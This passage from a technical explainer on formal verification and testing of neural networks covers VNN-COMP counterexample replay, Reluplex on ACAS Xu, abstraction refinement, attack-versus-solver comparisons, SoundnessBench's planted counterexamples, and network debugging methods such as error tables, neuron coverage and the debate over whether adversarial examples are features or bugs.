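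When the organisers of VNN-COMP replay a counterexample, they ignore the tool's reported outputs and compute their own with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. In earlier years they accepted inputs slightly outside the allowed set. Ladner and colleagues point out that this tolerance changes the question, because one tool could prove the original property while another returned a counterexample to the loosened one, and both would count as correct. Since 2026, inputs have had to meet the specification exactly. That year the replay also exposed a bug in the final processing step of a new tool, Agate, which had been corrupting its counterexamples.

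The point x = 5/6 is an awkward counterexample because y is exactly 0 there, so a small rounding error could determine whether the replay passes or fails. At x = 0.9, y is −0.2, which is far enough from 0 that a small rounding error would not change the result.

### Which counterexample the solver returns

The query for the two-neuron network has infinitely many solutions. Which one comes back depends on whether the solver also has an objective, a quantity to make as small as possible:

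| Objective | What the solver returns | In the two-neuron network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The first solution it finds | Any x from 5/6 to 1 |
| Distance from a given input | The nearest counterexample | x = 5/6, if the given input is 0 |
| The output y | The worst violation | x = 1, where y = −0.5 |

Simplex normally has a second phase that improves a solution according to an objective. Reluplex omits this phase because any violation answers the query. Its counterexample therefore need not be close to a familiar input or violate the property severely, and a different order of repairs could produce a different counterexample.

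Tjeng and colleagues look for any solution when deciding whether an image is robust within ε, and minimise the distance to the original image when measuring how robust it is. The Carlini–Wagner attack also tries to minimise this distance, but it gives only an upper bound on the minimum. A mixed-integer solver that runs to completion also proves that no closer counterexample exists, which takes extra work because the solver has to continue after finding its first counterexample.

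A solver without an objective can still narrow down the smallest change that alters a network's output by repeating the query with different limits. Katz and colleagues did this for one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary inputs. At one of them, Reluplex found counterexamples when each input value could change by up to 0.1, 0.075 or 0.05, taking 135, 239 and 24 seconds respectively. With a limit of 0.025, it proved in 609 seconds that there were none. The smallest change that alters the network's advice at that input is therefore between 0.025 and 0.05.

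According to Ladner and colleagues, the NNV tool from Vanderbilt University can compute the complete set of counterexamples, rather than a single one, when it analyses a network exactly. For the two-neuron network, this set would be the interval from 5/6 to 1.

A verifier can find a counterexample without using a solver. Several entrants in the 2026 competition first try a search that takes little computation. NNV runs the network on a fixed number of samples, and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, begins with projected gradient descent. The tools attempt a proof only when these searches fail.

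### Spurious counterexamples

The values x = 0 and a₁ = 1/3, which appeared before the split on neuron 1, satisfy only a simplified version of the query. The network itself gives y = 1 at x = 0, which is not a violation, so the counterexample is spurious, meaning it exists in a simplified model but not in the real system.

Abstraction can produce spurious counterexamples because it replaces a system with a simpler model that allows everything the system can do and possibly more. If the model has no violation, neither does the system, but a violation in the model may come from behavior that the simplification added.

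In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues used such false alarms to improve the model. They were checking hardware designs, and they illustrate the problem with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Suppose the model merges green and yellow into one state, "go". The real light can move from green to yellow, so the model must allow a step from "go" to "go". The model can therefore stay in "go" forever, which violates the requirement that the light always return to red, even though the real light always does.

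Their method is a loop:

1. Build a simplified model and check the property on it. If the property holds there, it holds for the real system.
2. If the check produces a counterexample, test whether the real system can behave in that way. If it can, report the counterexample.
3. If the counterexample is spurious, split one of the merged states so that it disappears, and check again.

On a Fujitsu chip design that their existing tools could not handle, the loop found a subtle error after three refinements.

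Elboher and colleagues applied the loop to neural networks by merging neurons. Their method first rewrites the network, using up to four times as many neurons, so that raising any one neuron's value either can only raise the output or can only lower it. It can then merge neurons of the same kind in the same layer. For neurons that raise the output, the merged neuron takes the largest of the incoming weights from each source and the sum of the outgoing weights. The smaller network's output is then never below the original's.

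Suppose the original network must never output more than 4. It outputs 3 on some input, but the merged network outputs 5. The verifier returns this input as a counterexample, and running the original network on it shows that the counterexample is spurious. The method then finds the original neuron that the merged one represents worst on this input. In one example from the paper, three neurons with the values 1, 4 and 2 share a merged neuron with the value 4. The neuron with the value 1 differs most from the merged neuron in both value and weights, so the method separates it from the others. If the refined network outputs 3.5 on the same input, that input is no longer a counterexample. In the worst case, the loop restores the whole original network, so it terminates as long as the underlying verifier does.

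The benefit of merging depended on the property. Elboher and colleagues combined their method with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and allowed 20 hours per query. On 90 queries about the advice for distant intruders, the combination solved 58 and Marabou alone solved 35. On 900 robustness queries, the combination solved 805 and Marabou alone solved 893, but the combination cut the median time on the 805 that both solved from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds. Merging evidently makes many queries much easier, but on some the repeated refinement takes more time than merging saves.

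A single refinement in this method may not remove the spurious counterexample. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) introduces one that does, and reports that it was 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than the closest earlier method. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) keeps the loop but changes the abstraction. It merges neurons with similar ranges of values, then adds an interval to the next layer that is wide enough to cover the resulting error.

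### Searching a finite set of changes

In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues divide the region around an image into small steps and use an SMT solver to search the resulting points exhaustively, layer by layer. This approach differs from both Reluplex and mixed-integer programming. The search is guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists, provided that the steps are minimal, meaning that if the label changes anywhere within a step, it also changes at one of the step's ends.

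This is reasonable for pixels, since a digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. It is an additional assumption for continuous inputs, such as the distance to another aircraft. Huang and colleagues call a search in the smallest possible steps impractical. Any misclassified image the method finds is a genuine counterexample, whether or not the assumption holds.

### What Reluplex found in ACAS Xu

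Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Some apply to nearly all of the 45 networks and others to just one, for a total of 171 queries. The hours in the table cover only the queries that Reluplex answered.

| Situation and required advice | Proved | Violated | Timed out | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score of "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 109.6 |
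| 2. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23.0 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, same heading: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.1 |
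| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11.1 |
| 9. Intruder near, previous advice "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27.7 |
| 10. Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

Reluplex proved the property being checked in 130 cases, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in five. The 166 answers took about ten days of computing. Low scores are better in ACAS Xu, so property 1 sets an upper limit on the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is no threat.

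Nearly all the violations concern property 2, and they turned out to be acceptable because the property was too strict. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after an earlier warning they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it.

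Counterexamples sometimes took longer to find than proofs. Finding the violation of property 8 took 11 hours and nearly 117,000 splits, while the 42 proofs of property 4 took five minutes each on average. But even the property 8 search was never more than 69 splits deep, out of a possible 300.

The same networks are now a much easier test. In the 2026 competition, the time limits for 186 ACAS Xu queries add up to six hours, an average of just under two minutes each.

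## What attacks and solvers find on the same network

An attack can miss a counterexample or find one further from the original input than the nearest one. A complete solver that finishes its search does neither. Researchers can therefore measure how far an attack falls short by running both on the same network with the same allowed changes to the input, as long as the network is small enough for the solver to finish.

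### Distance to the nearest counterexample

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, compared the Carlini–Wagner attack with Reluplex. They trained a digit classifier with three layers of 24 neurons and 97% accuracy, and used Mądry and colleagues' method to train a second version on adversarial examples. For each network and each of two distance measures, they tried to change the label of each of ten test images to each of the nine others, which gave 360 searches.

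Each search began with an adversarial example from the attack. Reluplex then looked for closer ones with the same wrong label. It repeated the query with different distance limits, as Katz and colleagues had done for ACAS Xu, until the upper and lower bounds on the smallest distance were less than 0.001 apart.

| Network | Measure of distance | Searches finished | Attack's average distance | Smallest distance, average | Average improvement |
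| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Largest change to a pixel | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | Sum of all changes | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | Largest change to a pixel | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | Sum of all changes | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The averages cover only the finished searches. In most of them, Carlini and Wagner's attack came fairly close to the optimum, although in many cases the nearest counterexample was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. In these cases, the attack had stopped at a local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues moved the starting image slightly towards the nearest counterexample, gradient descent found it. Random moves hardly helped, so an attacker without the solver's answer would not have known which way to move the image.

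Reluplex timed out in 171 of the 360 searches. Searches that measured distance by the sum of the changes were especially slow because the sum adds a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. The finished searches were not a random selection either. On the ordinary network, with distance measured by the largest change, the attack's average distance was 0.042 for the finished searches and 0.063 for all 90. The 11.6% gap therefore comes from cases where a counterexample was relatively close, and it could be larger in the others.

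The comparison also tested adversarial training. Reluplex finished on both the original and the adversarially trained network for 35 combinations of image and label, with distance measured as the largest change to any pixel. The average distance to the nearest counterexample rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Gradient masking can't explain this increase, because it makes counterexamples harder for an attack to find without moving them. No future attack can find counterexamples closer than the ones Reluplex found. But in seven of the 35 cases, the nearest counterexample was closer after adversarial training, by an average of 12.8%. The result also holds only for these images on a very small network.

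### The share of vulnerable images an attack misses

Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD and their mixed-integer verifier on several digit classifiers and counted errors instead of measuring distances. For some of these classifiers, the verifier either found a counterexample or proved that none existed for every test image, which gave the exact error rate under attack for the first time. Checking a full test set took about ten hours on eight processors.

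The table shows four networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. Each was trained against changes of up to the ε at which Tjeng and colleagues tested it. The last column counts an image as vulnerable if the network labels the original correctly but mislabels it after some allowed change. The percentages in that column can be calculated from the other three columns.

| ε | Error without attack | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images missed by PGD |
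| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At ε = 0.1, the two error rates differ by only 0.27 percentage points because most images are not vulnerable, but PGD missed about one in nine of those that are. At ε = 0.4, it missed more than two in five of the vulnerable images.

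Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by the distance to their nearest counterexample and ran PGD once on each from a random start to see which ones it missed. PGD nearly always succeeded when that distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. They explain this by the basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the attack ends at a counterexample. In the two-neuron network, the basin runs from 0.5 to 1, a quarter of the allowed inputs. When the nearest counterexample is almost ε away, counterexamples are likely to occupy only a small part of the allowed set, and the basin is likely to be small too.

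On a network with just 500 ReLUs, PGD found an error rate of 11.51% and the verifier found 14.36%. But the verifier timed out on about a sixth of the images, so the true rate could have been as high as 30.81%.

Both comparisons are dated, because each used a single attack on small networks before AutoAttack existed, and verifiers have become much faster since. No later study seems to have repeated Tjeng and colleagues' count with AutoAttack, so it is still unclear how many vulnerable images the current standard attack misses on ordinary networks. More recent work has instead tested attacks and verifiers on networks with known counterexamples.

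### Counterexamples hidden on purpose

Tjeng and colleagues noticed that their finding suggested a way to make a network look robust when it is not, by training it so that its adversarial examples lie almost ε away from the original inputs. Zhou and colleagues did something very similar in SoundnessBench to catch faulty verifiers. A wrong proof can go unnoticed when no other tool finds a counterexample, but if one has been planted in the network, the right answer is known in advance.

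The data are random. Each input consists of 10, 25 or 75 numbers between −1 and 1 with one of two labels assigned by chance, and ε is 0.2 or 0.5. To plant a counterexample, Zhou and colleagues change every number in an input by between 98% and 100% of ε and give the result the other label. They then train the network on a loss with two parts:

- One part pushes the network to give the planted input its wrong label. It drops to zero once the wrong label leads by 0.01, because a larger lead would make the counterexample easier for an attack to find.
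- The other part is adversarial training, which pushes the network to label everything else near the original input correctly. It uses the altered inputs that PGD produced in the latest 300 rounds of training, because training only on the newest ones undid what the network had learned from earlier ones.

These two parts work against each other, and both refinements were necessary. In tests on one architecture, an average of 5.8 to 10 out of ten planted counterexamples stayed hidden when both refinements were used. The average was at most 1.2 without the limit on the lead, and zero with only the newest altered inputs.

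The latest version, from December 2025, has 26 networks with ten planted counterexamples each. Zhou and colleagues attacked all the networks with AutoAttack and PGD, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. They discarded the 54 planted counterexamples that the attacks found, leaving 206. On two of the networks, they measured how far the planted inputs were from the nearest correctly labelled point. The average distances were 0.00026 and 0.00073, so a tiny change is enough to remove the error.

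They then gave four verifiers 100 seconds per query:

- α,β-CROWN, which went on to win the 2026 competition
- NeuralSAT
- PyRAT
- Marabou, in its 2023 and 2024 versions

These tools also missed most of the planted counterexamples. PyRAT found none. No verifier found any in the networks with two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, or in the vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches.

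A tool that finds no counterexample in 100 seconds makes no error if it returns "unknown", but three of the tools reported some of the false properties as proved. On a network with an average-pooling layer and nine planted counterexamples, α,β-CROWN reported all nine properties as proved when it split cases by the state of the neurons, and six when it split the range of inputs. NeuralSAT reported nine and three, respectively. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly reported 29 of 30 properties as proved on three other networks.

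The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to compute the range of values each layer can produce. The bug affected average-pooling layers, which move a window across an image and output the average of the values inside it. The window can move by less than its width, so that its positions overlap, as when a window three pixels wide moves one pixel at a time. But auto_LiRPA always treated the step as equal to the width. When they differed, it gave no warning and returned ranges that the network's real values could exceed. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi.

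Two verifiers that share a library can agree on a wrong answer, so agreement between tools is weaker evidence than it seems. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported every property in a set of vision-transformer queries as proved. No tool found a counterexample to any of these properties, and the organisers learned only later that the proofs were unsound.

SoundnessBench can also miss bugs if the errors they cause are small. Zhou and colleagues deliberately shrank the ranges inside α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. On the four networks they tried, the ranges had to shrink by between 26% and 50% before the planted counterexamples exposed the fault.

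The benchmark also does not measure how common hidden counterexamples are in ordinary networks, because Zhou and colleagues created these cases deliberately, using small networks, random labels and a loss designed to hide the counterexamples. Better search methods may eventually find them, and Zhou and colleagues recommend training the networks against the stronger attack if that happens. The benchmark is still in use, and Ladner and colleagues list 60 of its queries in the 2026 competition.

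SoundnessBench does show that even a very thorough attack can fail to find a counterexample to a false property. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the general argument. If counterexamples make up a share p of the allowed inputs, N independent random inputs all miss them with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, a thousand such inputs all miss with probability 99.9%. For a gradient attack, p is instead the share of starting points that lead to a counterexample. A failed attack therefore supports a claim of safety only if something else rules out very small values of p.

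### Why verifiers attack first

Verifiers usually begin with an attack, because one counterexample settles the query and a failed attack takes little time. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) compared its own tool, Charon, with Reluplex and ReluVal, two verifiers that did not use attacks, on 585 robustness queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Charon found counterexamples for 123 queries, Reluplex for one and ReluVal for none.

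Charon also returns to the attack throughout the search:

1. Run PGD on the allowed inputs. If it finds a counterexample, stop.
2. Otherwise, try to prove the property by computing a region that is certain to contain every possible output. If no output in this region violates the property, the property holds.
3. If the proof fails, split the allowed inputs into two parts and repeat both steps on each.

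Splitting helps the attack as well as the proof. On the two-neuron network, the attack fails from three quarters of the starting points between −1 and 1. A simple proof attempt fails too. Over this interval, ReLU(x − 0.5) is at most 0.5 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so y is at least 1 − 1.5 − 0.5 = −1, which does not rule out a violation. After a split at 0, the two halves behave differently:

| Part | What the attack does | What the proof attempt shows |
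| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 to 0 | Finds nothing | y is at least 0.5, so the property holds here |
| 0 to 1 | Succeeds from half of the starting points | y is at least −0.5, so the answer is still open |
| 0 to 0.5, after another split | Finds nothing | y is always 1, so the property holds here |
| 0.5 to 1, after another split | Succeeds from every start above 0.5 | Not needed |

The proofs rule out regions where the attack would have searched in vain, leaving a region where the gradient leads toward a counterexample. When an attack fails, Charon also uses the smallest lead that PGD found for the correct label, and the point where it found it, to help decide where to split the region and how precise the next proof attempt should be. Anderson and colleagues trained the rule for these choices on 12 ACAS Xu properties.

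This procedure might never end if the correct label's lead came arbitrarily close to zero, because ever smaller regions could resist both attack and proof. To guarantee termination, Charon stops when it finds a point where the lead is at most a small number δ. That point may come close to violating the property without actually doing so. This does not affect a "proved" verdict.

In *CLEVEREST*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added the PGD attack to Elboher and colleagues' method of merging neurons. The original method runs Marabou on every simplified network, even one so crude that it has many spurious counterexamples, which PGD can find much faster. Zhao and colleagues refine the network after each spurious counterexample and call the verifier only when PGD finds no counterexample. On 90 ACAS Xu queries, the combination solved 62 and the original method 41. On the queries that both solved,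 the combination cut the average time from 3,584 to 2,076 seconds. A true property still needs at least one call to the verifier, because PGD cannot prove it.

A tool can also save time by choosing which part of the allowed set to examine first. In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues do this for a network that differs slightly from one already checked, for example because an engineer has rounded its weights. They use the record of the earlier search to rank the parts by how likely they are to contain a counterexample. In tests on 1,445 queries, this was clearly faster when a counterexample existed. When none did, it took about as long as the best earlier method, because a proof has to cover every part regardless of order.

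Like Bunel and colleagues, *E-Globe* (2026) reduces verification to minimizing a single number, and it bounds the minimum from both sides. Any input gives an upper bound, and a proof gives a lower bound. The search stops with a counterexample if the upper bound is negative, or with a proof of the property if the lower bound is positive. Otherwise, the user still gets an interval that contains the minimum.

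SobolBox, which came 12th out of 13 in the 2026 competition, reports UNSAT without a proof. It samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes and reports UNSAT if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts high-confidence but unsound, since the true range may be wider.

### Differences between the two kinds of counterexample

Attacks and solvers also tend to find different violations. Those from PGD are often large, whereas a solver's can be so small that they depend on rounding. In the 2026 competition, a counterexample still earned full points if it missed violating the property by at most 0.0001 when the organisers replayed it. But such a counterexample did not count as evidence against a tool that had reported the property as proved.

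| | Gradient attack | Solver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | One forward and backward pass per step | Seconds to hours per query, and exponential in the number of ReLUs at worst |
| Access to the network | Gradients | All weights, and only layer types that the solver supports |
| Distance from the original input | Often larger than necessary | The smallest possible if the solver minimises it and finishes, otherwise anything allowed |
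| Degree of violation | Often large with PGD, slight with Carlini–Wagner | Anything from slight to severe, unless the solver looks for the worst case |
| Meaning of a failed search | A counterexample may still exist | UNSAT from a sound solver means that none exists, while a time-out leaves the question open |

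## Using failing inputs to debug a network

A programmer can often trace a failed test in an ordinary program to a particular line of code and rewrite it. A network has no such line, because nobody wrote its weights by hand and a single output can depend on thousands of them. Even the two-neuron network is hard to correct this way. Its output is −0.5 at x = 1, although the specification requires a positive number. An engineer could remove every violation by changing the weight −3 to −1.8, the bias −0.5 to −0.7 or the constant 1 to 1.6, since each change raises the output at x = 1 to 0.1. But these changes also raise the output at x = 0.6 from 0.7, which was acceptable, to 0.82, 1 and 1.3 respectively. The counterexample does not show which change is right, because that depends on what the output should be at other inputs.

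Debugging a network therefore usually means working through these steps:

1. Reproduce the failure by running the network on the input.
2. Collect more failures and look for what they have in common.
3. Decide whether the training data, the model or the specification is at fault.
4. Make a change, then test it on ordinary inputs and on failures that played no part in the repair.

The third step requires knowledge of the application. In ACAS Xu, for example, property 2 was violated because it was too strict, while the violation of property 8 came from a real error. Reluplex reported both in the same form, and only someone who knew how the system should behave could tell them apart.

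### Error tables

A list of misclassified photographs is hard to analyse, because nobody has recorded what varies from one to the next. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by using a program to generate the images. The program composes each road scene from 14 settings, including the background, the number of cars and their positions, and the brightness and contrast of the picture. Because the program places the cars, each image comes with its correct answer.

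The program samples settings, renders the image and runs a car detector on it. If the detector fails, the program adds the image to a set for retraining and writes a row in an error table. These rows come from the paper's illustration:

| Environment | Background | Car model | Distance | Sideways position | Brightness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tunnel | 12 | Toyota | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
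| Forest | 27 | BMW | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Forest | 11 | Toyota | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

For columns without a natural order, such as the car model, Dreossi and colleagues looked for the most common combinations of values. Of 500 failures, 13 showed a forest road with one white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera. They summarised this as a failure to detect white cars driving away on forest roads.

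For numerical columns, the paper uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points is most spread out. The largest entries in that direction were 0.74 for the first car's sideways position, 0.45 for brightness and 0.44 for contrast. The paper interprets large entries in two opposite ways. Its description of the method says they mark settings that do not matter, because the detector fails whatever their value, but its results say they mark settings to which the detector is sensitive. Failures alone cannot show which interpretation is right. If half of all the generated scenes were forests, half of the failures would be forests even if the background made no difference. An engineer needs to compare the failures with images the detector handled correctly.

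A better test of a pattern is whether it predicts new failures. Dreossi and colleagues restricted the sampler to the settings their analysis had picked out, such as a narrow forest bridge and cars with unusual designs. In 10,000 attempts it found 329 failures, while uniform random sampling found 103. However, a Halton sequence, which spreads its samples evenly over the settings, found 287 without using an error table.

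They then tested whether the failures were useful for retraining. The detector, squeezeDet, had learned from 1,500 generated images. On 750 others, its precision (the share of its detections that were real cars) and its recall (the share of cars that it detected) were both about 98%. For each sampling method, they collected 1,500 failures, added half to the training data and kept the other half for testing. The table gives the results on a mixture of the failures kept for testing:

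| Change to the training data | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Ordinary augmentation: cropping, flipping and blurring half the images | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| 750 failures from uniform random sampling | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| 750 failures from a Halton sequence | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| 750 failures from sampling that adapts to earlier results | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| 750 failures from random sampling with a minimum distance between scenes | 76.7% | 88.2% |
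| 250 images chosen with the error table | 76.6% | 88.1% |

The failures helped much more than ordinary augmentation, and the error table used a third as many images as random sampling to achieve about the same gain. But the failures were also new scenes, while ordinary augmentation alters scenes the detector has already seen. Dreossi and colleagues did not test adding 750 new scenes regardless of whether the detector failed on them, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing failures. All the images also came from the same generator, and the experiment did not test the detector on real photographs.

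Repeating the process made failures harder to find. The first three rounds took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. They regard the increasing time as an informal measure of growing assurance, though not a proof.

### Neuron coverage

An error table can only contain failures that somebody has found, and these may all come from one small part of the network's behaviour. Software engineers have a similar concern about their tests, so they measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests execute. Code coverage is useless for a network, because almost any input runs all the code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. For most of the systems in the paper, a single random input reached 100%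 code coverage but less than 10% neuron coverage.

DeepXplore runs several networks trained for the same task on each input and treats a disagreement as a sign that at least one is wrong, so nobody has to label the tests. It starts from an ordinary input on which the networks agree, then uses gradients to change the input so that one network disagrees with the others and neurons that earlier tests left inactive are activated. In one failure it found, a self-driving network correctly turned left for a picture of a road but turned right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darkened.

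Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total and found thousands of errors, averaging about one per second on a laptop. Retraining on the inputs that caused these errors improved accuracy by up to 3% compared with retraining on the same number of random or adversarial inputs. The method misses errors that all the networks share. This is a weakness because separately trained networks often make the same mistakes.

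It is much less clear that coverage contributed to this success. In the two-neuron network, the tests x = −0.5 and x = 0.6 activate one neuron each, so together they reach full neuron coverage. Both pass, with outputs of 0.75 and 0.7, yet every input from 5/6 to 1 violates the property. The tests miss this because the violation depends on how active a neuron is, and coverage only measures whether it was ever active.

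*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the errors credited to high coverage more likely came from the adversarial search that accompanied it. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested whether coverage is a good measure of test quality. They added a term to existing attacks that rewards higher coverage, and found that higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and a stronger bias towards particular output labels.

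*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment in which Yan and colleagues retrained networks on tests from a coverage-driven tool. The networks did not improve in proportion to the increase in coverage, and the tool was less effective than PGD. Researchers have since proposed refined criteria, and *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews one that works layer by layer. But an engineer has little reason to treat high neuron coverage as evidence that a network is well tested.

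### Regions and explanations from a solver

A solver can do something that neither an error table nor a coverage score can: prove that a whole region of inputs fails, such as the interval from 5/6 to 1 in the two-neuron network. With more inputs, it is useful to know which of them matter. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, define two kinds of minimal sets of input values:

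- An explanation of a prediction is a set of values that guarantees the prediction, whatever the other inputs are.
- A counterexample to a prediction is a set of values that guarantees a different prediction, whatever the other inputs are.

Their "counterexample" is a region rather than a single input, so "violating region" is a clearer name here. Both sets are minimal in that dropping any value from either would lose the guarantee.

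One of their examples is a small set of rules that predicts whether a customer will wait for a table at a restaurant. The prediction "will wait" has two explanations. In the first column, "some customers" means that the restaurant is neither empty nor full. The table shows where each explanation conflicts with each violating region:

| Violating region: the customer will not wait | Explanation A: some customers, wait of at most an hour | Explanation B: weekend, not expensive, wait of at most an hour |
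| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait of over an hour | Length of wait | Length of wait |
| Not a weekend, and not "some customers" | Customers | Weekend |
| Expensive, and not "some customers" | Customers | Price |

Every cell contains a conflict, because an input that matched both an explanation and a violating region would have two different predictions. Either list can therefore be computed from the other. An explanation has to contradict every violating region, so it needs "wait of at most an hour" to rule out the top row. Adding "some customers" rules out both other rows, which gives explanation A. Adding "weekend" and "not expensive" instead rules them out separately, which gives explanation B.

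Ignatiev and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for networks. The algorithm finds the smallest set of values that contradicts all the violating regions found so far, then uses a solver to check whether any input with those values gets a different prediction. If the answer is UNSAT, the set is an explanation. If it is SAT, the algorithm takes the input that the solver returns and goes through its values one at a time, dropping each only if the solver proves that the different prediction still holds without it. The remaining values define a new violating region, and the algorithm repeats the process.

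One experiment used ReLU networks that tell handwritten 5s from 6s in images whose pixels are either black or white. For one image of a 5, 20 pixels could vary and the rest were fixed. Each of the 20 pixels was an explanation by itself, because if it is black, the network predicts 5 whatever the other 19 are. The network predicts 6 only when all 20 pixels are white, which is the single violating region.

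An explanation of a wrong prediction is useful for debugging because it shows which parts of the input are enough to cause the error. If they all lie in the background of a photograph, for instance, the object is irrelevant to the error. Unlike a conclusion drawn from a pattern in an error table, this one has a proof. However, each solver query can take exponential time and the number of explanations can grow exponentially, which is why Ignatiev and colleagues let only a few pixels vary.

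### What an adversarial example diagnoses

None of these methods explains why training produced the error. Researchers have disagreed about whether adversarial examples are caused by a fault in the network.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the cause lies largely in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

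average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robust if this remains true after the worst allowed change δ to each input:

average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor a dog's ears over a faint texture that predicts "dog" equally well. If the network relies on the texture, an attack can change it in ways a person would not notice.

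Their main experiment tested whether adversarial changes contain such features:

1. Train a classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Alter each training image slightly so that the classifier gives it a chosen wrong label.
3. Replace the image's correct label with that wrong label.
4. Train a new network on these images, and test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. When the wrong labels were random, the new network still labelled 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, each class always received the same wrong label, so learning from the visible content of the images would lead to wrong answers, but the new network still labelled 43.7% of the test images correctly. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify real images.

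Several researchers replied. Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the altered images with random labels also contained faint traces of robust features, which could explain at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. This leakage does not affect the stricter version of the experiment, in which robust features point to the wrong label. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it still worked on normal test images. He sees the original experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answer in *Discussion and Author Responses* that such errors also pass on useful features, such as a link between green backgrounds and frogs.

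*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), the most important reply, describes an attack that pushes one network towards the wrong label while keeping ten similar networks on the correct one. The resulting images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas images from ordinary PGD fooled a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with his images, the network trained on them scored 2.5% on normal images, so these adversarial examples contained almost nothing useful.

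Nakkiran also built a case in which training is clearly at fault. The task is to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A large network, trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

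Engstrom and colleagues accept that bugs can cause adversarial examples and say they never meant to deny it. They claim that fixing such bugs will not be enough as long as networks also rely on non-robust features. The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, and the important question for debugging is how to tell the causes apart.

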